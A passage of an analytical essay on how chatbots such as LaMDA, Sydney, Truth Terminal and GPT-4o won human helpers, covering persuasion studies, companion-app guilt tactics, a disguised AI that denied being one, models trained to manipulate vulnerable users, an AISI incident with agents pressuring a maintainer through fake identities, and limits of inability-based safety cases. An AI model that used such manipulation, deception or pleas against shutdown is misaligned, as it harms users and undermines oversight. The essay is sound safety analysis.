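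Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group thought it quite likely. They also asked how confident people would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67%. This gap may help explain why few of the many people who wonder about a chatbot's feelings campaign for its rights.

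Yes-or-no questions produce different figures. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 Americans in waves between 2021 and 2023, and a fifth of them said AI was already sentient, according to the website BroBible. But 30% said there was already an AI that could do any task a human can, which was false at the time, so some respondents evidently had a loose idea of what the terms meant.

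The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on people in 70 countries, reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". Agnew, the project's research director, gives the sample as 1,023 people and says that a third of people have considered that AI might be conscious. The question doesn't support that summary, because a person could say yes after a chatbot correctly guessed that they were sad.

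In these surveys, the share of people who believe AI is conscious ranges from a small minority to a majority, depending on the question. Most of the surveys date from 2024 or earlier, and chatbots have since become much more capable.

### Does belief in a mind make people obey it?

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see a mind in ChatGPT also follow its advice. Participants answered 40 quiz questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw a second answer, supposedly ChatGPT's, and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz before, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

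Participants changed their answer 58% of the time when ChatGPT's advice contradicted it. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to change their answer, and perhaps slightly less likely (r = −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Those who thought it more intelligent followed its advice more.

However, deferring to a chatbot about populations is rather different from acting on its behalf. Lemoine acted on what he took to be LaMDA's wishes rather than deferring to it on matters of fact, and the quiz included no wishes for people to act on. Believing that ChatGPT has feelings is no reason to trust what it says about Colombia, but it might be a reason to object when a company deletes it.

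*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression in a dialogue mattered more than apparent knowledge to whether a chatbot seemed conscious. LaMDA and Sydney produced plenty of both. The same cue made the chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less so to others. That fits the reception of Sydney, whose declarations of love disturbed Roose and won Gaitskill's sympathy.

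### A robot that asked to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested how people respond to a robot's plea. They invited 85 people, nearly all of them students, to spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions about things like pizza and pasta. The researchers told participants they were testing an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's responses from a script.

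At the end, a voice over the loudspeakers told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For a randomly chosen half, the robot then objected, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 (30%) left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 (2%) whose robot stayed silent. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 43 percentage points, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

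Those who did switch the robot off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. The researchers also varied its manner. It joked and talked about itself with some people and was strictly businesslike with others. The friendly manner had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on. People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because the plea surprised them.

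Some participants who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about pressing the wrong thing. The 30% who left it on therefore include people who were only puzzled by the plea. Participants also gave up nothing by leaving the robot on, and 70% of those who heard the plea still switched it off.

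People can also feel sympathy for a robot and still obey someone who tells them to hurt it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks for its mistakes. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, although many showed compassion for the robot. In Horstmann's own experiment, nobody insisted that participants switch the robot off.

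### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

A language model can make a similar appeal when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They held 200 short conversations with each app, said goodbye at the end of each one and recorded the reply. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages except the goodbye, which the researchers picked at random from a list.

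Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. The most common type told users they were leaving too soon, and about a fifth of the manipulative replies suggested that the user leaving would hurt the chatbot. These replies came after only four exchanges. The figures don't show whether the companies designed them or the models had simply learned how clingy characters talk.

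To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random. They could then press a button to end the conversation immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that produced it.

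| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
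| Grabbing the person by the arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A promise to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

The needy plea kept people 26 seconds longer than a polite farewell did, but guilt does not seem to have been the cause. Participants rated their guilt, anger, curiosity and enjoyment afterwards, and differences in guilt did not account for the extra time or messages. Many stayed out of politeness, or to argue. When De Freitas and colleagues read 50 conversations containing replies to the plea, 54% of the replies were polite and 21% were hostile. One person told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

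The promise of one more thing worked far better than any expression of distress, though it had the advantage that people had to reply to hear what Jessie would say. The promise also did the app no apparent harm, whereas the needy plea made people much more inclined to quit.

This seems to count against any theory that GPT-4o's users stayed loyal because the model begged them to. But Jessie was a stranger, and a plea that sounds creepy after 15 minutes might be touching after a year. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of acquaintance, though 15 minutes is too short to form much of a relationship. They also tested only the promise of one more thing, which depends on curiosity rather than affection.

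### How many people are attached?

In May 2026, Rainie and Husser surveyed 1,000 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social purposes (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). Such people make up 27% of American adults who use the internet, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Of the 1,000, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 36% agreed that AI cared about their wellbeing. If they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Multiplying 24% by 27% suggests that about 6% of online American adults would miss it a lot.

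The 27% figure is based on a broad definition of social use. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Many of the 27% presumably ask a chatbot how to handle a difficult colleague without thinking of it as company.

OpenAI has tried to measure attachment from conversations instead of asking people about it. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It was looking for people who might be attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, as Raicu, who directs an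 internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes. The number of people is therefore

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, and that a system for finding something so rare will also flag people who don't have it. If a share p of users are really attached, and the system catches a share r of them but wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then the share it flags is

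pr + (1 − p)f

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of users are attached, and the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of the rest. It would then flag 0.15% of users, the share OpenAI reported. But about 560,000 of the 1.2 million people flagged would be false alarms, and the system would have missed 160,000 users who were attached.

Even so, 1.2 million is a better guide to the scale of serious attachment than the number of people who signed petitions. It covers a single week, and different people may show signs in other weeks, so the total over a year could be larger. It also comes from October 2025, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI did not publish an equivalent figure for the months when most people were talking to GPT-4o.

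In OpenAI's comparison of the models, clinicians who reviewed answers to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In a separate automated test, the update met OpenAI's standards 97% of the time, while the previous GPT-5 met them only 50% of the time. By the company's own measure, the problem persisted after GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote the standards and trained the update to meet them, so an outside test would be more convincing.

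### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on attachment, a joint project by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything the person liked).

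Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those with the expressive voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text. People who discussed personal subjects were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own subjects, though also slightly lonelier. Both differences in dependence are the opposite of what we would expect if warmth and intimacy made people dependent.

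The comparison has a weakness because the voice itself affected how long people talked, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing only people who spent equal time leaves out any dependence that the voice caused by keeping them talking. It also matches keener text users with more reluctant voice users, who may have differed from the start.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their starting scores. This result is the one most often used to suggest that heavy use harms people, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and saw slightly less of other people. The study had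 no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Most participants felt far less attachment than GPT-4o's defenders describe. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After the first week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were also using the chatbot because the study required it, whereas the people who mourned GPT-4o had mostly chosen it themselves and kept coming back.

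### A week with a hidden AI

In romance scams, criminals spend weeks winning a victim's trust before they ask for money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether a language model could build that trust as well as a person. The researchers told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained university staff member, and the other was a program that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in a supporting role.

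The researchers disguised the program by having it split long messages into bursts, add typing errors, wait before answering and go offline at night. They also instructed it to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the 22 people who finished the study, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the program than in the human partners (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another said its company was "almost addictive".

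The percentages amount to about 10 people and 4 people. Every volunteer got both requests, so the way to test the difference is to set aside those who gave both partners the same answer and ask whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the program, the split is 6 to 0, and the probability of a result at least that uneven is

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

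If only three of them did, the split is 7 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The evidence is stronger for the result on trust than for the one on obedience.

The requests also differed, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the program recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger motives. Ten of the 32 volunteers who started dropped out.

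Still, the study gives some idea of how a model's words can affect people who aren't thinking about AI. The volunteers liked an attentive correspondent who always had time for them; they were not responding to a machine's plight or the novelty of talking to one. GPT-4o's users described much the same qualities in it, although they knew it was an AI.

### What short experiments miss

The experiments and the four cases both show that expressions of distress and warmth affect people, including many who know they come from a machine. A robot's plea led some students to leave it on, an AI companion's plea delayed a goodbye, and people trusted an attentive program more than a person. Horstmann and De Freitas randomly assigned who heard each plea, so their results are better evidence that the words made the difference than the stories of LaMDA or Truth Terminal.

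However, participants only gave up 26 seconds or installed an app, whereas Lemoine lost his job, Andreessen gave $50,000, and GPT-4o's defenders campaigned for more than a year. A brief hesitation over a switch does not show that people would become devoted to a machine they knew for longer. They might equally get bored with it, as they do with most apps.

Experiments of this size could also overlook the people who matter most here. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would make a serious sacrifice for a chatbot. The probability that a trial of 981 people includes none of them is

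(1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁸¹ ≈ 0.91

The trial would probably show nothing dramatic, but a service with 800 million users would have 80,000 such people. Laboratory averages therefore don't rule out a large and determined campaign.

A much bigger trial would find some of these people, but no ethics board would let researchers try to persuade them to give up their jobs or savings. The nearest substitute is to study users after a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, as happened with Replika in 2023. Such cases show how much people suffer when they lose a companion, but not how they became so fond of it.

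## Whether the influence needed intent or technical skill

The Nao robot's scripted plea kept some students from switching it off, even though the robot had no intent. Intent is harder to rule out in LaMDA, Sydney, Truth Terminal and GPT-4o, because nobody scripted their replies and a language model can produce text that looks very much like a plan.

### Four features of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed how philosophers and computer scientists define manipulation. They found that the definitions draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Writers disagree about which are essential, so it helps to look for each one separately.

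A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training or reduces its loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects that leads from the system's output to its reward. For a chatbot that learns from users' ratings, one path is

reply → user's feelings → user's rating → reward

This path includes the user's feelings, so the chatbot has an incentive to change them. It may still not do so, for example because training stopped too soon.

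GPT-4o fits this pattern best, since OpenAI trained at least one version of it partly on users' ratings. LaMDA fits less well, because Google's software chose among candidate replies partly by how interesting they were, which favoured striking answers but not answers that would win an advocate. Ayrey trained Truth Terminal to imitate his own conversations, so its training did not reward it for attracting money. Microsoft never described the training that gave Sydney its manner, so outsiders can't tell whether it fits.

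According to Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. This definition concerns how the system produces its output and does not require consciousness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a European ban on techniques that manipulate people "purposefully", adopts the same definition and adds that the system need not plan as a human does. Lawmakers disagree about whether intent should matter. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in Britain.

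Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has proposed more concrete conditions inspired by criminal law. The system must have alternatives, be able to observe whether the result happens, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. Truth Terminal's itemized request to Andreessen comes closest to meeting them. The model could have written something else, and it could see at least the replies to its posts that Ayrey let through. The list also reads as if the model expected payment. But it's unclear how the model benefited, because it could not spend the money and its training had not rewarded it for getting any. Even if the request was intentional, the much larger sums came later from traders in a coin that a stranger had launched, and nothing suggests the model foresaw that.

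Carroll and colleagues also discuss a definition of agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. Sydney fits this definition poorly, because it kept returning to the subject of love whatever Roose wrote. A person who wanted to win Roose's affection would probably have tried something else after a few refusals. A clumsy planner might also have persisted, but Sydney's repetition looks more like a model stuck in a pattern.

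The record for LaMDA and GPT-4o is too poor for this kind of analysis. Lemoine cut and rearranged his interview with LaMDA, and researchers have not studied the conversations that GPT-4o's defenders had with it. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure intent in a language model, though Carroll and colleagues hope that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually help. Nobody has yet shown whether any of the four systems intended to gain supporters.

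Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If they are aware of the attempt and accept it, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion. By this standard the four systems mostly persuaded people, because they made their appeals openly. LaMDA asked for recognition as a person, Sydney declared its love, and Truth Terminal posted a bitcoin address. But people could not see how others had shaped the words. Readers of Lemoine's interview could not see what had been cut, nor could Truth Terminal's followers see the drafts that Ayrey passed over. Few GPT-4o users probably knew that other people's ratings had made it more agreeable.

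Some definitions require a hidden goal instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective they don't know about. GPT-4o's flattery would count as manipulation only if a training signal is an objective, which is debatable. Covertness also doesn't always match what people find objectionable. De Freitas and colleagues reasonably classed replies like the companion Jessie's "I exist solely for you" as manipulative, although that line hid nothing.

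Judging harm means asking whether someone would have been better off if the system had acted differently. Lemoine would probably have kept his job longer, though he might say that speaking out was worth the loss. People who bought GOAT near its peak lost nearly everything they put in, but some of them would otherwise have bought another memecoin that fell just as far. Roose had trouble sleeping after talking to Sydney. For GPT-4o, the answer differs between users, and no existing study can show how many it helped or harmed.

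GPT-4o has the clearest incentive and Truth Terminal has the strongest case for intent, but none of the systems clearly has all four features. People still changed what they did, so the influence must have had other sources.

### Imitating human characters

The simplest source of this influence is the human writing from which these models learned to talk about love and fear. Carroll and colleagues point out that novels and other training data also contain many examples of manipulation, which developers would struggle to remove because manipulation can be subtle.

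Training on such text gives the model no incentive to affect anyone. The model's loss depends on how well it predicts the next word of an existing text, not on how anyone reacts to what it writes. A model can therefore learn to write a moving plea without any feedback from readers.

If imitation matters, models never trained on users' approval should also produce emotional appeals. The base version of Llama 3.1 had no such training and could still rant in Sydney's style, although its training data probably included Sydney's actual words. Truth Terminal's early lines about not wanting Ayrey to delete it are a less clear example, because it learned from conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had trained further.

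Imitation does less to explain why GPT-4o gained so many devoted users, since its competitors had learned from much the same books and websites.

### Training on approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented example of a company accidentally making a chatbot more sycophantic. Two days after finishing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage. Restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours.

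OpenAI describes how training on user ratings can make a model more flattering. For example, someone might tell ChatGPT they are about to quit their job and put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One possible reply raises doubts and another applauds their courage. If users give the applause more thumbs-up ratings, and training rewards those ratings, the model becomes more likely to applaud the next person. This doesn't require the model to understand that flattery pleases people. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up is feedback of this kind, since it records the user's immediate reaction to the reply and not whether the restaurant succeeded.

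OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy that a model needed to pass before release, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The trial with a small group of users was little help because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on that measure.

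OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and it did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. The update lasted only a few days, whereas people had been growing attached to GPT-4o for almost a year. Still, OpenAI normally considers what users like when it chooses reward signals, so milder pressure of the same kind may have operated for much longer.

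*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

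A little algebra shows why a model might learn to discriminate in this way. Suppose that a share v of users are vulnerable. A manipulative reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by g, but lowers anyone else's by c. Manipulating everybody changes the average rating by

vg − (1 − v)c

If v is 0.02, this is positive only when g is more than 49 times c, so training would usually discourage it. Now suppose that the model manipulates only the users who seem vulnerable. It correctly identifies a share r of those who are, and wrongly picks out a share f of the rest. The change is then

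vrg − (1 − v)fc

In an invented example, g and c are equal, the model identifies 80% of vulnerable users, and it wrongly picks out 1% of the others. The result is 0.016g − 0.0098g, or about 0.006g, which is tiny but positive, so training would favour the manipulation. A company that watched only the average rating would see a slight improvement.

Behaviour like this is harder to separate from intent. The model consistently treats people differently according to how they are likely to respond, and Carroll and colleagues want the word "intent" to cover systematic patterns of this kind. But repeated small adjustments in training could produce the pattern without the model reasoning about it. The users in Williams and Carroll's experiment were simulated, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people. The experiment does show that a company could train a model to do so unintentionally,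 and that ordinary testers might never see it.

### Audiences as a filter

Influence can also grow without anyone planning it, because users post the outputs that move them and readers pass on the ones they like. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a memorable plea. If users publish half of those 100 pleas and nothing else, strangers will see 50 pleas a day from a system that is unremarkable 99.99% of the time.

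Something similar probably happened with Sydney, whose best-known conversation was far longer than most. With Truth Terminal, Ayrey selected first, and the public then spread the jokes it liked best. According to the parasite hypothesis of Lopez and Douglas, some chatbot personas lasted because their words got users to copy them.

The evidence for this route is indirect. To test it, researchers would need to compare shared outputs with a random sample of the same chatbot's outputs, and the companies hold those records. The route also can't explain every case, because many GPT-4o users became attached through private conversations that no audience had selected. Still, people who found the model irritating presumably left, and those who enjoyed it stayed to defend it.

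Sharing and imitation can reinforce each other. Sydney's declarations of love are far more common on the web than its advice on everyday matters such as buying a rake, so later models learn a more dramatic version of Sydney than most Bing users encountered.

### People with motives of their own

Many people around the models had aims, whether or not the models did. Lemoine wanted to convince engineers that LaMDA was a person, Ayrey wanted Truth Terminal to argue its own case, and GOAT's holders wanted its price to rise. OpenAI presented GPT-4o as warm and companionable because it wanted people to enjoy using it.

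Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation that nobody intended and set aside cases where people use AI to manipulate others. The four cases don't fit neatly into these two categories. OpenAI wanted users to like GPT-4o but did not want it to encourage their worst impulses, and the same training produced both results. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unexpectedly, so a company can't excuse itself by showing that its model had no intent.

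Human instructions can also make a model much more manipulative. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The models used manipulative tactics most when researchers explicitly told them to. But *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told them which tactics to use.

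More recent models have used influence as a step towards completing a task. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, AI agents created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, 2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained action directed at real people and organizations, which is much better evidence of intent than anything LaMDA, Sydney, Truth Terminal or GPT-4o is on record as doing.

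### The inability argument in premises

None of the four systems needed technical skill to gain supporters. They do seem to have needed some skill with words, since LaMDA's first answers to Tiku were flat while its answers to Lemoine were fluent. How much verbal skill is needed seems to depend heavily on the listener, since a single scripted sentence was enough for some of Nao's students.

This matters for the inability argument, which people often shorten to the claim that a model can't do serious harm if it can't hack, build or buy anything. The full argument has three premises.

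1. Causing the harm requires certain means, such as money, computers, online accounts or physical work.
2. The model can't obtain or use those means by itself.
3. Nobody will supply the means or act on the model's behalf.

If all three premises are true, the model can't cause the harm, but that conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about other people. *Safety Cases* illustrates inability with a robber who won't steal a diamond because he is an infant and can't walk. His inability protects the diamond from him only if no adult is devoted enough to steal it for him.

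Most of the work in a real inability argument is showing what the model can't do. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team, which plays the adversary, lists ways the model or its users could cause the harm. It then designs safe proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones. Developers train the model on demonstrations of these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary use would not reveal. If the model still fails, the developers must argue that it will keep failing after release and that the red team hasn't missed a strategy somebody else would find.

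One of their examples is an AI system that gathers money and power on the internet. The suggested proxy task is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for hiring people to do small online jobs. Truth Terminal would surely have failed, and that result would have been accurate but rather misleading, because within months of joining X the bot had a wallet worth millions on paper, a foundation and people looking after its legal affairs.

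The four cases give no reason to doubt that serious harm requires means. They also support the premise that the models could not obtain those means alone, because a person had to open the wallet, find the lawyer or organize the petition every time. They contradict only the premise that other people would not help. Lemoine, Ayrey, Andreessen and GPT-4o's campaigners all did things for a system that it could not do for itself.

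But the people in these cases did not help with anything very dangerous. A defender of the inability argument can therefore narrow the premise to the claim that nobody will supply the means for serious harm. The cases don't refute this claim, because someone who would sign a petition for a chatbot, or even risk their job for it, might refuse immediately if it asked them to hurt someone.

The narrower premise is still a demanding one, because it covers everyone who uses the model. If n people talk to a chatbot, and each has the same small, independent probability q of supplying dangerous help, the chance that at least one of them does so is

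1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a given user is both willing and able to help, is one in a billion, the chance that at least one of 800 million users would help is about 55%. Nobody knows the true value of q, and very few people have access to anything that could cause a disaster. The example only shows that "almost nobody would do it" is a much weaker claim than "nobody would do it" when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

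Clymer and colleagues' argument is stronger than the short form because it requires the developer to show that the model would be harmless even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. If a model could do no damage with those resources, it doesn't matter who might supply them. GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, passes easily, because it would have produced only rambling paragraphs even if an admirer had given it money and a data centre.

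Such generous assumptions are much harder to make about human helpers. A model with skilled and willing helpers can bring about whatever they are able to do, including many things it can't do itself. Technical tests often measure uplift, the extra knowledge or ability that a model gives someone who already wants to cause harm. A persuasive chatbot could instead make someone want to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues' definition of causing a catastrophe covers this, because it includes catastrophes that would have been unlikely without the AI's direct involvement. Their sample proxy tasks, such as answering questions about bioweapons or finding flaws in a computer network, don't test for it.

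Developers could add tasks that involve people, such as getting a volunteer to open an account for the model. Gressel and colleagues did something similar when their program asked people to install an app. Such a test would show whether the model can get a small favour from a typical stranger within a week, but it would reveal much less about its influence on the rare devoted user.

### How the companies treat persuasion

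OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests for severe risks. It removed the category in April 2025 when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that many problems of persuasion need society-wide solutions and did not fit its criteria for severe harm. It also mentioned its work on standards for showing where digital content comes from.

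Some outsiders objected. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update nine days after announcing the change. Nothing connects the two events, and a test of whether GPT-4o could change people's opinions by argument might well have missed its tendency to agree with them.

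OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, again covers persuasion, now called "harmful manipulation", alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for attachment, which takes months to develop, but monitoring can only find harm after it has started.

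OpenAI's framework lists influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples of manipulation. A chatbot that people come to love without anyone directing it is a different problem. OpenAI also sets a very high threshold for severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which a model would cross if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so make severe harm more likely. Google calls this level exploratory. It classes manipulation as misuse, meaning the danger comes from a person who exploits the model. It recommends only moderate security for a model at this level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

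Google's framework relies on the argument that a model below all its thresholds is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm. Google's own research suggests that this inability is hard to establish for manipulation. The nine studies tested whether AI could influence people's choices in areas such as investments and dietary supplements. King reports that the AI was least effective on health, and that success in one area did not predict success in another. A model's failure to influence choices about supplements is therefore little evidence that it can't influence investments, and perhaps even less that it can't lead people to campaign to save it.

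The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but none for persuasion. It discusses manipulation under misalignment, where the evidence for safety may include signs that a model does not tend to deceive or manipulate its users. Anthropic acknowledges that the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", which makes it an inability argument too. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation.

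OpenAI's and Google's definitions assume that somebody sets out to manipulate people, and neither company has a threshold for a model that attracts willing helpers by accident. The companies can fairly say that their policies exist to prevent disasters, and that a petition is not one.

### Small, undirected, controlled and reversible

One objection is that the four systems gained little. LaMDA won one committed advocate, few people signed the petition for Sydney, and Andreessen could easily afford his gift. GOAT looks like an exception because it lost over $1.3 billion in paper value after its peak, more than OpenAI's example of a severe loss. But buyers certainly lost far less in cash.

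Lemoine, Gaitskill and GPT-4o's users were also not working towards any common goal set by a model. People stayed in control throughout. Microsoft restricted Sydney, Ayrey and his associates managed Truth Terminal's money, and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o but brought it back after subscribers complained in August 2025. OpenAI's framework describes loss of control partly as being unable to shut a model down reliably. The company had not lost control, because it could have refused to restore the model, as it did six months later. But GPT-4o's popularity had made it harder to withdraw, without any need for the model to resist.

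Most but not all of the effects were reversible. OpenAI undid the sycophantic update in about a day, but Lemoine did not get his job back, and people who bought GOAT at its peak are unlikely to recover their money. If the families suing OpenAI are right about GPT-4o's effect on their relatives, some of the harm was permanent.

This reply describes what happened between 2022 and 2026 well, and it deserves some weight. More than a billion people now use AI, and if chatbots could easily talk users into serious violence or sabotage, there would probably be clearer examples by now. People are often better at resisting than the famous cases suggest. Roose turned down all of Sydney's requests, and most people who heard Nao's plea switched it off anyway.

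But none of these reassuring facts limits persuasion itself. The gains were undirected because the models showed no lasting goal, and developers are now building agents that pursue goals for days. People controlled the money because Ayrey held the passwords, and a future custodian might hand them over. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it had never published the weights, and many of the model's supporters wanted it to publish them. OpenAI's policy treats the dangers of persuasion as mundane and reversible, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, does not expect them to stay that way.

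That argument shows only that the modest results so far are weak evidence about systems with lasting goals, their own accounts and no off switch, not that greater harm is likely. To judge the risk from those systems, we need to know what they would have to do that LaMDA, Sydney, Truth Terminal and GPT-4o did not.

### What directed harm would need

A model that set out to cause harm through people would first need a goal that lasted beyond one conversation. Sydney lost its memory whenever a user started a new chat. From April 2025, GPT-4o could draw on a user's past chats, but there is no sign that it pursued one aim across many users. Truth Terminal came closest to having a lasting goal, because it repeated the same wishes over several months, though Ayrey's choices may account for much of that consistency.

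A model with a harmful aim would also have to find someone with access to a laboratory, a power grid or a company's servers, and then win that person's loyalty. The people who supported these four systems came forward by themselves, and most could offer nothing more dangerous than time, money or publicity. Williams and Carroll's models learned to identify users who were easy to manipulate, but not users who would be useful.

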